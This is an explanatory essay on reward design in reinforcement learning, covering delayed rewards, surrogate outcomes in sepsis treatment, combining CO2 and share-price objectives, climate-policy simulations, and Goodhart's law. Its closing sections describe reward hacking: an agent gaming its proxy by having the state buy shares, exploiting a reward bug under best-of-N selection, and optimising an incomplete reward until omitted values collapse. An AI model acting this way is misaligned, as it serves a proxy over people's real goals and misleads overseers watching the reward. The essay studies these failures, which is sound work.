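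RUDDER assumes that the agent has many finished episodes and that the network can find patterns in them that explain the return. The RUDDER paper warns that the network struggles with very long sequences and that redistributing the reward can create spurious rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one simpler scheme, which gives every step an equal share of the return. This can work over many episodes because useful actions turn up more often in episodes with high returns.

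These methods complicate the bottleneck claim. RUDDER replaces the reward function, but it learns the replacement from data and keeps the designer's goal the same, so it is at least as reasonable to credit its gains to a better algorithm as to better reward design.

### Atmospheric CO2 as a reward

The world's climate history amounts to one unfinished episode. A designer might still reward the climate agent each year for slower growth in the concentration of CO2 in the air, which stations around the world measure accurately. One part per million (ppm) of CO2 weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes. About half of each year's emissions stay in the air, and the land and oceans absorb the rest, according to CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm*. If a policy cuts emissions by a billion tonnes a year, the effect on annual growth is:

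1 billion × 0.5 ÷ 7.8 billion ≈ 0.064 ppm

Annual growth varies by far more than that for other reasons. Live Science's *CO2 levels reach record new high, locking in more global warming* reports growth of 2.4 ppm in 2023 and 3.5 ppm in 2024. That increase of 1.1 ppm is about 17 times the effect of the policy. The World Meteorological Organization has since put growth at 3.6 ppm in 2024 and 2.8 ppm in 2025. *Record rise in carbon dioxide levels during 2024* (Carmo, 2025) lists continued emissions, wildfires and weaker absorption by land and oceans among the causes of the 2024 jump. Growth slowed in 2025 partly because the land recovered after El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. An agent judged on these figures would have learned that its 2024 policy was very bad and its 2025 policy much better, even if it had done the same thing in both years.

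Averaging over more years helps, but slowly. Suppose natural swings in annual growth have a standard deviation of 0.5 ppm and are independent from year to year. The agent would need about 240 years of data for a change of 0.064 ppm to be twice the standard error of the average, and nothing else could change in that time.

The pandemic was a larger test. In *Societal shifts due to COVID-19 reveal large-scale complexities and feedbacks*, Laughner, Neu and colleagues (2021) estimated that CO2 emissions fell by 5.4%, or 1.9 billion tonnes, in 2020. They calculated that this should slow the growth of atmospheric CO2 by 0.13 ppm a year, well within natural variation, and satellite measurements showed no clear departure from the earlier trend. "We all expected to see it this time, too," co-author David Schimel said of the missing slowdown, as quoted in Rasmussen's *A Climate Conundrum*. Australian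 wildfires had released 634 million tonnes around the start of the year, equal to a third of the reduction. In the team's models, the oceans also absorbed less CO2 as emissions fell, which offset about 14% of the reduction.

Annual CO2 growth at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which has the longest-running record, fell from 2.54 ppm in 2019 to 2.0 ppm in 2020. But UC San Diego, which maintains the record, notes that growth was also 2.0 ppm in 2014, when there was no pandemic. Nobody here disputes that lower emissions left less CO2 in the air than there would otherwise have been, but we can't tell from the measurement alone what growth would have been without the drop in emissions.

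In Atari, a researcher can test an action's effect by running the game again with a different action. Researchers can't measure the pandemic's effect on atmospheric carbon dioxide this way, because there is no second Earth without the pandemic to use as a control. *On the Detection of COVID‐Driven Changes in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* used many runs of a climate model instead. In the simulations, the drop in emissions kept carbon dioxide growth lower until December 2021, and the effect peaked in February 2021, ten months after the deepest cut. Even so, the researchers could formally detect the effect only when they made the cut two or four times as large as the real one. An agent could learn from such simulations, but it would also learn any mistakes in the model.

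Better measurement can recover some of the signal. The Met Office's *CO2 forecast for 2025* subtracts the estimated effect of El Niño and its opposite, La Niña, which reveals a temporary slowing in 2020. *Regional impacts of COVID-19 on carbon dioxide detected worldwide from space* found that, between February and May 2020, CO2 over many of the largest emitting regions was 0.14 to 0.62 ppm lower than expected without the pandemic. If such corrections to the reward halved the standard deviation in the example above, the wait would fall from about 240 years to about 60, which is still far too long for anyone setting policy.

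### Surrogate outcomes

A designer who can't wait for the late outcome can reward an earlier measurement that predicts it, which medical researchers call a surrogate. The usual condition for a valid surrogate, which goes back to Prentice's *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogate. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient had should not change the prognosis. A measurement can correlate with the late outcome and still fail this condition.

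Sepsis treatment shows how hard it is to find an early measure that can stand in for survival. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if those fail to restore blood pressure, drugs called vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a traditional target of 65 mmHg for average arterial pressure, but adds that a single target now looks inappropriate and that doctors still debate the balance of fluids and vasopressors. Two patients can reach 65 mmHg with different mixtures of the two. If one mixture does more harm to the kidneys or lungs, the patients' chances of survival differ even though their blood pressure is the same. A reward based on blood pressure would then not teach the agent to prefer the safer mixture, which is the choice doctors most need help with.

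*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) combines several early measurements, since a treatment is less likely to affect the late outcome in a way that none of them captures. The method needs an older dataset that records both the early measurements and the late outcome. Researchers use it to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements, then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in average prediction between the treated and untreated groups. In a Californian job-training experiment, the team found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

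The index gives the right answer if the early measurements together capture the whole effect of the treatment, and if they predict the late outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old data. A value function in TD learning is similar, since it predicts the eventual return from the current state. It has the same weakness, because an action will get the wrong amount of credit if it affects the future in a way the state doesn't record.

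Surrogates can fail badly even when the reasoning behind them is sensible. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. The trial had enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, so an agent rewarded for suppression would have kept prescribing them.

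For the climate agent, national emissions are a much better surrogate for CO2 concentration than most surrogates are for their targets, because scientists understand well how emissions affect concentration, and the ocean's response in 2020 offset only a small part of the cut in emissions. Share prices react in seconds, but the agent's reward includes them as a second goal, not as an early measurement of CO2.

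### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

Komorowski and colleagues (2018) rewarded the late outcome itself. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, they trained an agent on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care stays. They divided each record into four-hour steps and sorted patients into 750 states by their measurements and history. At each step the agent chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It received no reward until the end of the record, when the reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not.

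The agent learned from decisions that doctors had already made, without treating anyone itself. The team tested it on about 79,000 stays from a separate database. They estimated that its policy was better than the doctors', and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

The second finding could arise even if doses made no difference. Suppose stable patients have a 10% risk of dying and deteriorating patients a 40% risk, and doctors give moderate doses to the first group and high doses to the second. A system that recommends moderate doses for everybody will agree with the doctors only about the stable patients. Mortality will be 10% where they agree and 40% where they disagree, even though following the system would save no one. Researchers can adjust for severity as far as the records show it, but a doctor may have noticed something that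 nobody wrote down.

A different weakness is that the estimate of the policy's value can depend on very few patients. To judge a policy that nobody followed, researchers give more weight to patients whose treatment resembled it. If doctors had a 50% chance of making the system's choice at each of 18 steps, they would make it at every step for about one patient in 262,000. The test data contain fewer than a third as many stays. Less strict matching lets more patients count, but a few of them can still dominate the result.

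In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) ask whether the system in such studies had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients effectively support the estimate, and whether the system would behave as intended with future patients. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the system's recommendations for individual patients in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* and disputed the claim in the original paper's title. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) describe the work more modestly, as showing how reinforcement learning could make "useful recommendations towards optimal treatment decisions".

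This case counts against the bottleneck claim. Few rewards outside games are as clear as whether a patient is alive after 90 days, and a hospital can record it easily and without dispute. The researchers had no way to try the agent's decisions and see what happened. Even with a better reward, they would not have known whether the sicker patients died because of their doses.

Later studies have had the same problem. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was mostly lower where doctors' doses were close to the model's. A 2022 editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, describes the same pattern for a system that recommends fluid doses, but calls its clinical usefulness limited because nobody had tested it prospectively, on new patients. Yu and Huang (2023),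 in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still call evaluation a severe challenge. They built a reward from the main factors in mortality and indicators in treatment guidelines, which gives the agent earlier feedback but reintroduces the risks of surrogates.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how critical-care physicians respond to AI recommendations, scoring their choices against experts' ratings of the possible treatments. These ratings are available immediately, unlike 90-day survival, but they depend on what experts already believe about fluids and vasopressors. A system that had found a better treatment than the experts knew of would therefore score badly.

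## Combining conflicting signals: CO2 and fossil-fuel share prices

Even if CO2 readings arrived promptly and without noise, the climate agent's designer would still have to combine them with the share prices of fossil-fuel companies, because standard training methods maximise a single number. This step is called scalarisation, and its simplest form is a weighted sum.

Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it measures an action's consequences in the world, instead of a rater's opinion of the action beforehand. For an agent meant to reduce global warming, they suggest a reward based on measured CO2 levels. They also list stocks as a signal, but don't propose pairing CO2 with fossil-fuel share prices. The pairing is a useful thought experiment because the two signals often favour different policies.

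### What a share price measures

CO2 levels are close to what climate policy is meant to control. A fossil-fuel company's share price responds much faster, but it reflects what investors expect the company to earn. A war that interrupts oil supplies abroad can raise the price even when the agent has done nothing. An announcement that the government will delay a carbon tax can also raise it, whether or not the delay happens. The agent could push the price up directly by having the state buy shares.

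Shareholders want fossil-fuel share prices to rise, but a climate campaigner may welcome a fall. If the designer rewarded falling prices, the CO2 and share-price signals would mostly favour the same policies, leaving little to trade off.

Even a shareholder may want different things in the short and long term. In *Revealing the Oil Majors' Adaptive Capacity to the Energy Transition*, Radovic, Kruitwagen and Schroeder de Witt trained agents to run large oil companies in a simulation covering 2020 to 2040. The agents were rewarded for paying dividends and penalized for negative returns, negative company value or low payouts. They learned to sell oil assets early, borrow heavily and buy low-carbon assets. Dividends and company values were highest at the end of the simulation, but the strategy risked a considerable fall in company value at first. A climate agent rewarded for this year's share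 prices might therefore discourage a strategy that it would encourage if it were rewarded for prices in 2040.

The result depends on the settings of the game. Low-carbon assets returned 8% to 10% a year and debt cost 4%, so borrowing to buy them was likely to be profitable. In every scenario, the world also limits warming to 1.5°C, which is bad for oil companies that don't change.

### Three plans and one weight

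Suppose the climate agent can choose between three plans and knows what each would do.

| Plan | Cut in emissions | Change in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | +20% |
| B | 30% | −5% |
| C | 60% | −40% |

All three plans are on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. A plan D that cut no emissions and made the shares worthless (0%, −100%) would not be on it, because A also cuts no emissions and is better for share prices.

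With a weight of w on the emissions cut and 1 − w on the share-price change, the scores are:

A: 0 × w + 20 × (1 − w) = 20 − 20w

B: 30 × w − 5 × (1 − w) = 35w − 5

C: 60 × w − 40 × (1 − w) = 100w − 40

B beats A when 35w − 5 is greater than 20 − 20w, which happens when w is above 25/55, or about 0.45. B beats C when w is below 35/65, or about 0.54. The agent therefore picks B, the compromise, only when w is in the narrow range between these values. Moving w from 0.4 to 0.6, which a designer might consider a slight adjustment to a balanced reward, switches the agent from A, which leaves emissions unchanged, to C, which cuts them by 60%.

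A weight of 0.5 means that cutting emissions by one percentage point is worth exactly as much as raising share prices by one percentage point. It is hard to think of a reason why that should be true, so the weight is not as neutral as it looks.

### How units change the weights

What a weight means depends on the units of the signals. Suppose the country emits 400 million tonnes of CO2 a year, so that B cuts 120 million tonnes and C cuts 240 million. In the table, w stays at 0.5 and share prices stay in per cent, and only the unit for emissions changes.

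| Unit for emissions | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per cent | 10 | 12.5 | 10 | B |
| Million tonnes | 10 | 57.5 | 100 | C |
| Billion tonnes | 10 | −2.44 | −19.88 | A |

Each plan scores highest in one of the three cases, although the plans and the stated weight stay the same. When emissions are measured in million tonnes, each percentage point of emissions counts four times as much as before, which is the same as setting w to 0.8 in the original units. In billion tonnes, emissions hardly count. The training code would run without an error in all three cases.

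A common remedy is to divide each measurement by its range across the available options. Emissions cuts run from 0 to 60 and share-price changes from −40 to +20, so both ranges are 60 and B still wins with equal weights. But if the designer adds plan D, the range for share prices doubles to 120. Each point of share price then counts half as much, so adding a plan nobody would choose switches the agent's pick from B to C.

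### A compromise that no weight selects

Now suppose we replace the compromise with B2, which costs shareholders more. It cuts emissions by 30% and lowers share prices by 15%. B2 is still on the Pareto front, since A cuts emissions less and C lowers share prices more. Its score is 45w − 15. To beat A it needs w above 35/65, or about 0.54, and to beat C it needs w below 25/55, or about 0.45, so no weight lets it beat both.

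A plan halfway between A and C would cut emissions by 30% and lower share prices by 10%. A weighted sum scores this plan at the average of A and C, so at least one of A and C always scores as high or higher. B2 also cuts emissions by 30% but lowers share prices by more than 10%, so it scores below the halfway plan, and therefore below A or C, whenever share prices have any weight. If they have none, C wins easily. The original B could win with some weights because it lowered share prices by only 5%.

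*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes such plans as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, where no linear weighting favours them. Such regions could easily occur in climate policy. For example, a half-finished transition may be expensive if a country has to maintain its gas network while paying for a larger electricity grid.

A compromise exists, but no value of w makes the agent choose it. A designer who tuned w by trial and error would see the agent switch from A to C as w passed 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that there was no compromise.

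Whether this matters depends on how often the agent makes the choice. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an average cut of 30% and an average fall of 10%, which is better than B2. A delivery company that makes a similar choice thousands of times could alternate. A country that tosses the coin once gets either no cut in emissions or a 40% fall in share prices, and many people would prefer the certainty of B2.

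### Other ways to combine measurements

Designers can replace the weighted sum with other rules. Each needs a judgement that the measurements don't supply.

| Method | Rule for this example | What people have to decide | Choice among A, B2 and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Make the largest cut that lowers share prices by no more than 20% | The limit | B2 |
| Priority ordering | Make the largest cut, and use share prices only to break ties | The order | C |
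| Non-linear utility | Take the cut minus (fall in share prices)² ÷ 20, ignoring any rise | The shape of the penalty | B2 |
| Pareto front | Show people all three plans | Which plan to adopt | Whichever they pick |

A constraint works well when there is a real threshold, such as the load at which a power line fails, but share prices have no such threshold. If the limit moved from 20% to 14%, the agent would switch from B2 to A and stop cutting emissions. Within the limit, it would accept any fall in share prices for even the smallest extra cut in emissions.

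A priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, has a similar weakness. Two plans will almost never cut emissions by exactly the same amount, so share prices will almost never affect the choice. Designers can soften the rule by setting a target for emissions and using share prices to choose among the plans that meet it. With a target of a 30% cut, B2 and C both qualify and B2 wins on share prices, but the result depends mostly on where the target is set.

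The non-linear utility in the table penalizes large falls in share prices much more than small ones. B2 scores 30 − 15²/20 = 18.75, while A scores 0 and C scores 60 − 40²/20 = −20. Dividing by 100 instead of 20 would raise C's score to 44 and B2's to 27.75, so C would win. The number 20 is therefore another weight that needs as much justification as w did.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Suppose the 40-point fall under C happens over five years, at 8 points a year. Squaring each year's fall and adding the squares gives 5 × 64 = 320 instead of 1,600, which reduces the penalty from 80 to 16. C again scores 44 and wins. To avoid this, the designer has to calculate the penalty from the total fall so far and include that total in the agent's observations.

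Showing people the Pareto front lets them decide after seeing what each plan would do, which is easier than choosing w in the abstract. In multi-policy learning, the agent learns a separate policy for each of many trade-offs. But the number of trade-offs grows quickly with the number of measures. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two measures and 1,001 for five. If the agent finds its policies by trying different weights, it will also miss B2. And the front covers only what the designers measured, so if they left out jobs, the plan that would best protect employment may not be on it.

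Silver and Sutton propose another option, a user-guided reward function. It could be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and that feedback corrects how the network combines the signals. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

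This would even allow non-linear combinations, and it is plausible for fitness, where one person wants the result and can feel it within weeks. Climate policy, however, has millions of users with opposing interests, many of whom would have to say whether they were satisfied before most of the effects arrived.

### Is a single number enough?

Some researchers think these difficulties come from using a single number at all. The dispute began when Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was rewarded only for the outcome of each game of Go, but it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate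 problems.

Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, since a squirrel rewarded for survival time would need much the same skills as one rewarded for something else. If they are right, a poorly chosen reward won't necessarily make an agent less capable. A climate agent rewarded only for share prices might come to understand energy markets as well as one rewarded only for CO2, and use that understanding to increase emissions. Their hypothesis is about what an agent can learn to do, so it gives a designer little help in getting the agent to do the right thing.

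Silver and colleagues also claim that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods built for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. A method that can handle lists can therefore also handle single rewards, but the reverse isn't true.

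Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums miss some good solutions, such as B2, and that no single number can represent a priority ordering. The first objection is correct but applies only to weighted sums. The non-linear utility above is also a single number, and it selects B2.

The second objection is harder to avoid. Suppose emissions have strict priority, with a weight w of 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for share prices. A plan that cuts emissions by an extra 0.1 points gains 0.099 from the cut. If it also lowers share prices by a further 10 points, it loses 0.1, so the agent rejects it even though emissions should come first. A higher weight fixes this case, but the same problem will return with a smaller difference in emissions. A large enough weight would work for a fixed list of plans, where there is a smallest difference in emissions, but no weight is large enough when emissions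 vary continuously, because the difference can be arbitrarily small.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt when people change their minds. Suppose a new government raises w from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, the scores of A, B2 and C are 12, 3 and 0. An agent that has learned only these totals can't work out the new ones, because the totals don't show how much of each came from emissions. An agent that has learned the two effects separately can calculate the new scores of 8, 12 and 20 immediately and switch to C.

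This is a good reason to keep the measurements separate while the agent learns. But the agent can still combine them into a single number when it chooses a plan, as the agent in the example does with a weighted sum. Designers could resolve much of the dispute by storing the measurements separately and combining them only when the agent has to act.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for learning, knowledge and imitation, but they argue that animals have several drives that do not reduce to one. An animal must respond to pain immediately, for example, but can leave hunger for hours or days. They also think that building a general AI around a single reward would greatly increase the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Their concern is about an agent pursuing an incomplete goal, but a list of rewards can be incomplete too.

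### Which goals a reward can express

Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out more exactly what a single reward can express. Most of their results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Driving gives a simpler version. Suppose an agent travels along two roads and may drive on the left on both or on the right on both, but must not switch. If a reward makes "left on both" and "right on both" equally good and better than anything else, then left and right must be equally good on each road. But then switching sides between roads is just as good, which the designer wanted to rule out. The designer can solve this by including the side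 chosen on the first road in the state, so that the reward on the second road can depend on it.

Abel and colleagues found such cases when they generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward. They designed an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists, but it requires a complete model of a finite environment, which nobody has for a national economy. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

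Bowling and colleagues started from people's preferences instead of a list of acceptable policies. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The examples in the table's last column are not theirs.

| Axiom | What it requires | A climate goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
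| Completeness | For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | A committee has no view on whether lower emissions make up for lost mining jobs |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | A committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | Closing mines in the north or the south is equally bad, but drawing lots is better than simply picking one |
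| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Emissions have strict priority over share prices |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event | A 15-point fall in share prices matters more if prices have already fallen by 25 points |

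The strict priority breaks continuity because no gamble between C and D is exactly as good as A. With emissions first, C is better than A, and A is better than D. A gamble with even a tiny chance of C and otherwise D has a higher expected cut in emissions than A, so it is better than A. With no chance of C, the gamble is just D, which is worse than A.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function whose expected value ranks all the prospects correctly. Bowling and colleagues point out that a designer could then reward each step with the change in utility it causes. In the share-price example, a fall from 25 to 40 points below the starting price would earn −(40² − 25²)/20 = −48.75, and the yearly penalties would add up to the right total. In general, calculating this reward requires the whole history, but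 the fifth axiom removes that need.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that adding up rewards is not always enough, even for rational preferences. Unless they also satisfy an additivity axiom, some need a second signal that multiplies later rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for tasks that have several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and tasks that depend on what could happen as well as what does.

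Completeness is probably the hardest axiom to meet when designing a climate reward function. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues note that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. They recommend being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. A designer can store more history or use a non-linear utility, but if a committee has no view on how to compare emissions with jobs, neither method will supply one.

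*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* also describes a simple case in which a reward always exists. If the designer already knows the right action in every state, the reward can be +1 for that action and −1 for any other, much like the reward for each correct choice in the ten-choice task.

### Climate policy in simulation

Researchers have trained agents on simplified climate policy, mostly in a model called AYS. It tracks excess carbon in the atmosphere (A), economic output (Y) and a stock of knowledge about renewable energy (S). Carbon slows economic growth, and a larger economy needs more energy, which comes from fossil fuels unless there is enough renewable knowledge. Without intervention, the model ends with high carbon and a stagnant economy. In the good outcome, there is no excess carbon, and output and renewable knowledge grow without limit.

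Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tried three reward functions in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* Each year, their agent can do nothing, halve economic growth, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or do both.

| Reward function | What the agent receives each year |
|---|---|
| Planetary boundary | The squared distance from limits on carbon, output and renewable knowledge |
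| Policy cost | The same amount, halved if the agent uses one policy and quartered if it uses both |
| Sparse | 1 for reaching the good ending, −1 for crossing the carbon or output limit, otherwise 0 |

The first two already combine conflicting measurements. To calculate the distance, the designer has to add carbon, dollars and energy, which have no common unit. Researchers using AYS rescale each quantity to between 0 and 1, which sets the weights just as the choice of units did for the three plans.

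Wolf and colleagues trained four learning algorithms with each reward. The planetary-boundary reward led to the good ending most consistently, but the successful agents began similarly under all three rewards. In about three-quarters of their first 50 actions they used both policies together, and in the rest they only made renewables cheaper. The agents with the policy-cost reward used the policies at the start despite the penalty, and later chose more often to take no action.

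Changing the algorithm while keeping the same reward also changed the results a great deal. PPO did better than the other algorithms with the planetary-boundary reward but worse with the other two rewards, and A2C struggled even after considerable tuning. From some starting points, agents seemed certain to fail whichever reward or algorithm they used. Wolf (2022), in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, attributes these failures to strong feedback loops in the model. The experiments used only three random seeds, but they don't suggest that the reward alone limited the agents' performance.

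A challenge on reaching net zero in the UK came closer to the share-price example. According to RangL's *Engineering the reward function*, its organisers combined the cost of carbon emissions with the profits of the UK energy sector. They also considered using the reward to limit job losses, and added random changes in energy prices so that the agent would learn to cope with them. Both main terms are in money, which avoids comparing tonnes with percentages, but the price of a tonne of carbon acts as the weight. If a policy reduces profits by £3 billion and emissions by 40 million tonnes, it raises the reward only if the carbon price is above £75 a tonne. Governments publish official carbon prices, but setting them still requires judgement.

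In AYS and the RangL challenge, one agent controls everything. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) extended AYS to several agents, which could represent countries. Each has its own economy and renewable knowledge, but they share one atmosphere. When all of them received the planetary-boundary reward, they usually reached the good ending. The success rate was about 88% for one agent and 90% for eight. It was 94% when the eight agents started from different positions, but the results for eight agents came from only two random seeds.

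The results were much worse when the two agents had different rewards. When one had the planetary-boundary reward and the other was rewarded only for economic output, the success rate fell to 7%. Carbon damages the economy in the model, so the second agent consistently chose to make renewables cheaper, but it did not choose to slow growth. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues instead rewarded the second agent for increasing atmospheric carbon, its actions overwhelmed those of the first.

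Giving every agent the same reward did not always prevent conflict either. In another experiment, both agents had the planetary-boundary reward, but carbon did less damage to one agent's economy. That agent earned more reward, and the pair reached the good ending less often. When carbon did only a quarter of the usual damage to its economy, the agent behaved much like one rewarded for output alone. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that it received too little information about how its actions affected the climate. Countries might agree on a reward function and still pursue different policies, because climate change affects them differently.

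Rudd-Jones and colleagues also had to discount later rewards. Without discounting, an agent with the planetary-boundary reward could earn more by merely slowing down an opponent that was raising carbon than by reaching the good ending, which would have stopped its yearly rewards.

The agents could not negotiate, and each one's algorithm treated the others as part of the environment, so the 7% result is not an estimate of how often real cooperation would succeed. Rudd-Jones and colleagues call their choice of reward "fairly arbitrary" and describe the work as preliminary. They plan to use a richer model called RICE-N, in which regions can trade and negotiate.

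AYS is also a poor test of what to do when goals conflict permanently. Its good ending is the best possible result for both carbon and economic output, so the agent must sacrifice some growth only on the way there. The model has no share prices, and no one in it remains worse off because fossil fuels have disappeared. A designer who used only AYS would never have to decide how much permanent loss to shareholders to accept for a further cut in emissions.

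## Proxies: why one number stops measuring progress

Any rule the climate agent's designers use to combine CO2 and share prices produces a proxy for what they want. The proxy may track the true objective well when they choose it but badly after training, because training reinforces behavior that raises the proxy, whether or not that behavior serves the objective.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

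In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. People more often cite a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity they wanted to monitor. If a school's funding depends on test scores, Goodhart's law predicts that the scores will become a worse guide to what pupils know, and Campbell's law predicts that the teaching will also get worse as lessons turn into test practice.

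*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified in 2018. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and the table extends that example to all four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Choosing players by height |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so a high score is partly luck | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player |
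| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Some extremely tall people have health problems that stop them playing |
| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | Thicker soles make players taller but no better |
| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | Candidates lie about their height |

Some drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats without preventing deaths. The failure was causal, because improving the proxy did not improve the outcome it stood for. A climate agent that raised share prices by having the state buy shares would be gaming its proxy.

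### Selecting on noise

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the true values of many policies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a proxy adds independent noise with the same distribution. If a policy scores 4 on the proxy, the most likely explanation is a true value of 2 and noise of 2. That combination takes two moderately unlikely events, but it is about 55 times as likely as a true value of 4 with no noise, or a true value of 0 with noise of 4, each of which takes one very unlikely event. True values equally far above and below 2 are equally likely, so a policy that scores 4 is worth 2 on average.

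Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If V is the variance of the true values, N is the variance of the noise, and both have a mean of zero:

average true value = score × V / (V + N)

With three times as much variance in the noise as in the true values, a score of 4 is worth only 1.

The policy's expected value is below 4, but it is still a better choice than one that scored 3. Under these assumptions, choosing a higher score always helps on average, though by less than the difference in proxy scores.

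This depends on the noise having few extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A rare software bug can do similar damage. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a bug and gets a reward of 100, although its true value is 0. Every other answer's reward equals its true value, which follows the same normal distribution as before. A program generates a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

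| Answers to choose from | Average reward of the chosen answer | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 64.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Choosing from 100 answers works better than choosing from 10, because the program finds better honest answers and usually no exploit. With 10,000, it almost always finds one. Someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement from the top of the table to the bottom.

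### What the reward leaves out

Even a noise-free proxy can fail if it omits something people care about. Suppose a government divides £100 billion between clean energy and hospitals, and the value to people is the product of the two amounts in billions. With £20 billion for clean energy and £80 billion for hospitals, the value is 1,600. An agent rewarded only for clean energy spending moves money out of hospitals, and at £50 billion each the value has risen to 2,500. Moving more money lowers the value but still raises the reward, so the agent continues. When clean energy has £99 billion and hospitals have £1 billion, the value has fallen to 99.

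*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, in a broad class of cases, optimising an incomplete reward leaves people worse off. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the reward includes only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The main theorem gives conditions under which people's welfare falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer includes and whichever algorithm the agent uses. In the paper's example, a recommendation system has four attributes, and the reward covers two of them. The system eventually does more harm than good, whichever two the reward covers.

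The theorem assumes that people want more of every attribute, and that limited resources eventually make it impossible to raise one without lowering another. Pushing the world further in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, typically because each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or requires more resources. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage, and the agent must keep optimising the same proxy without limit.

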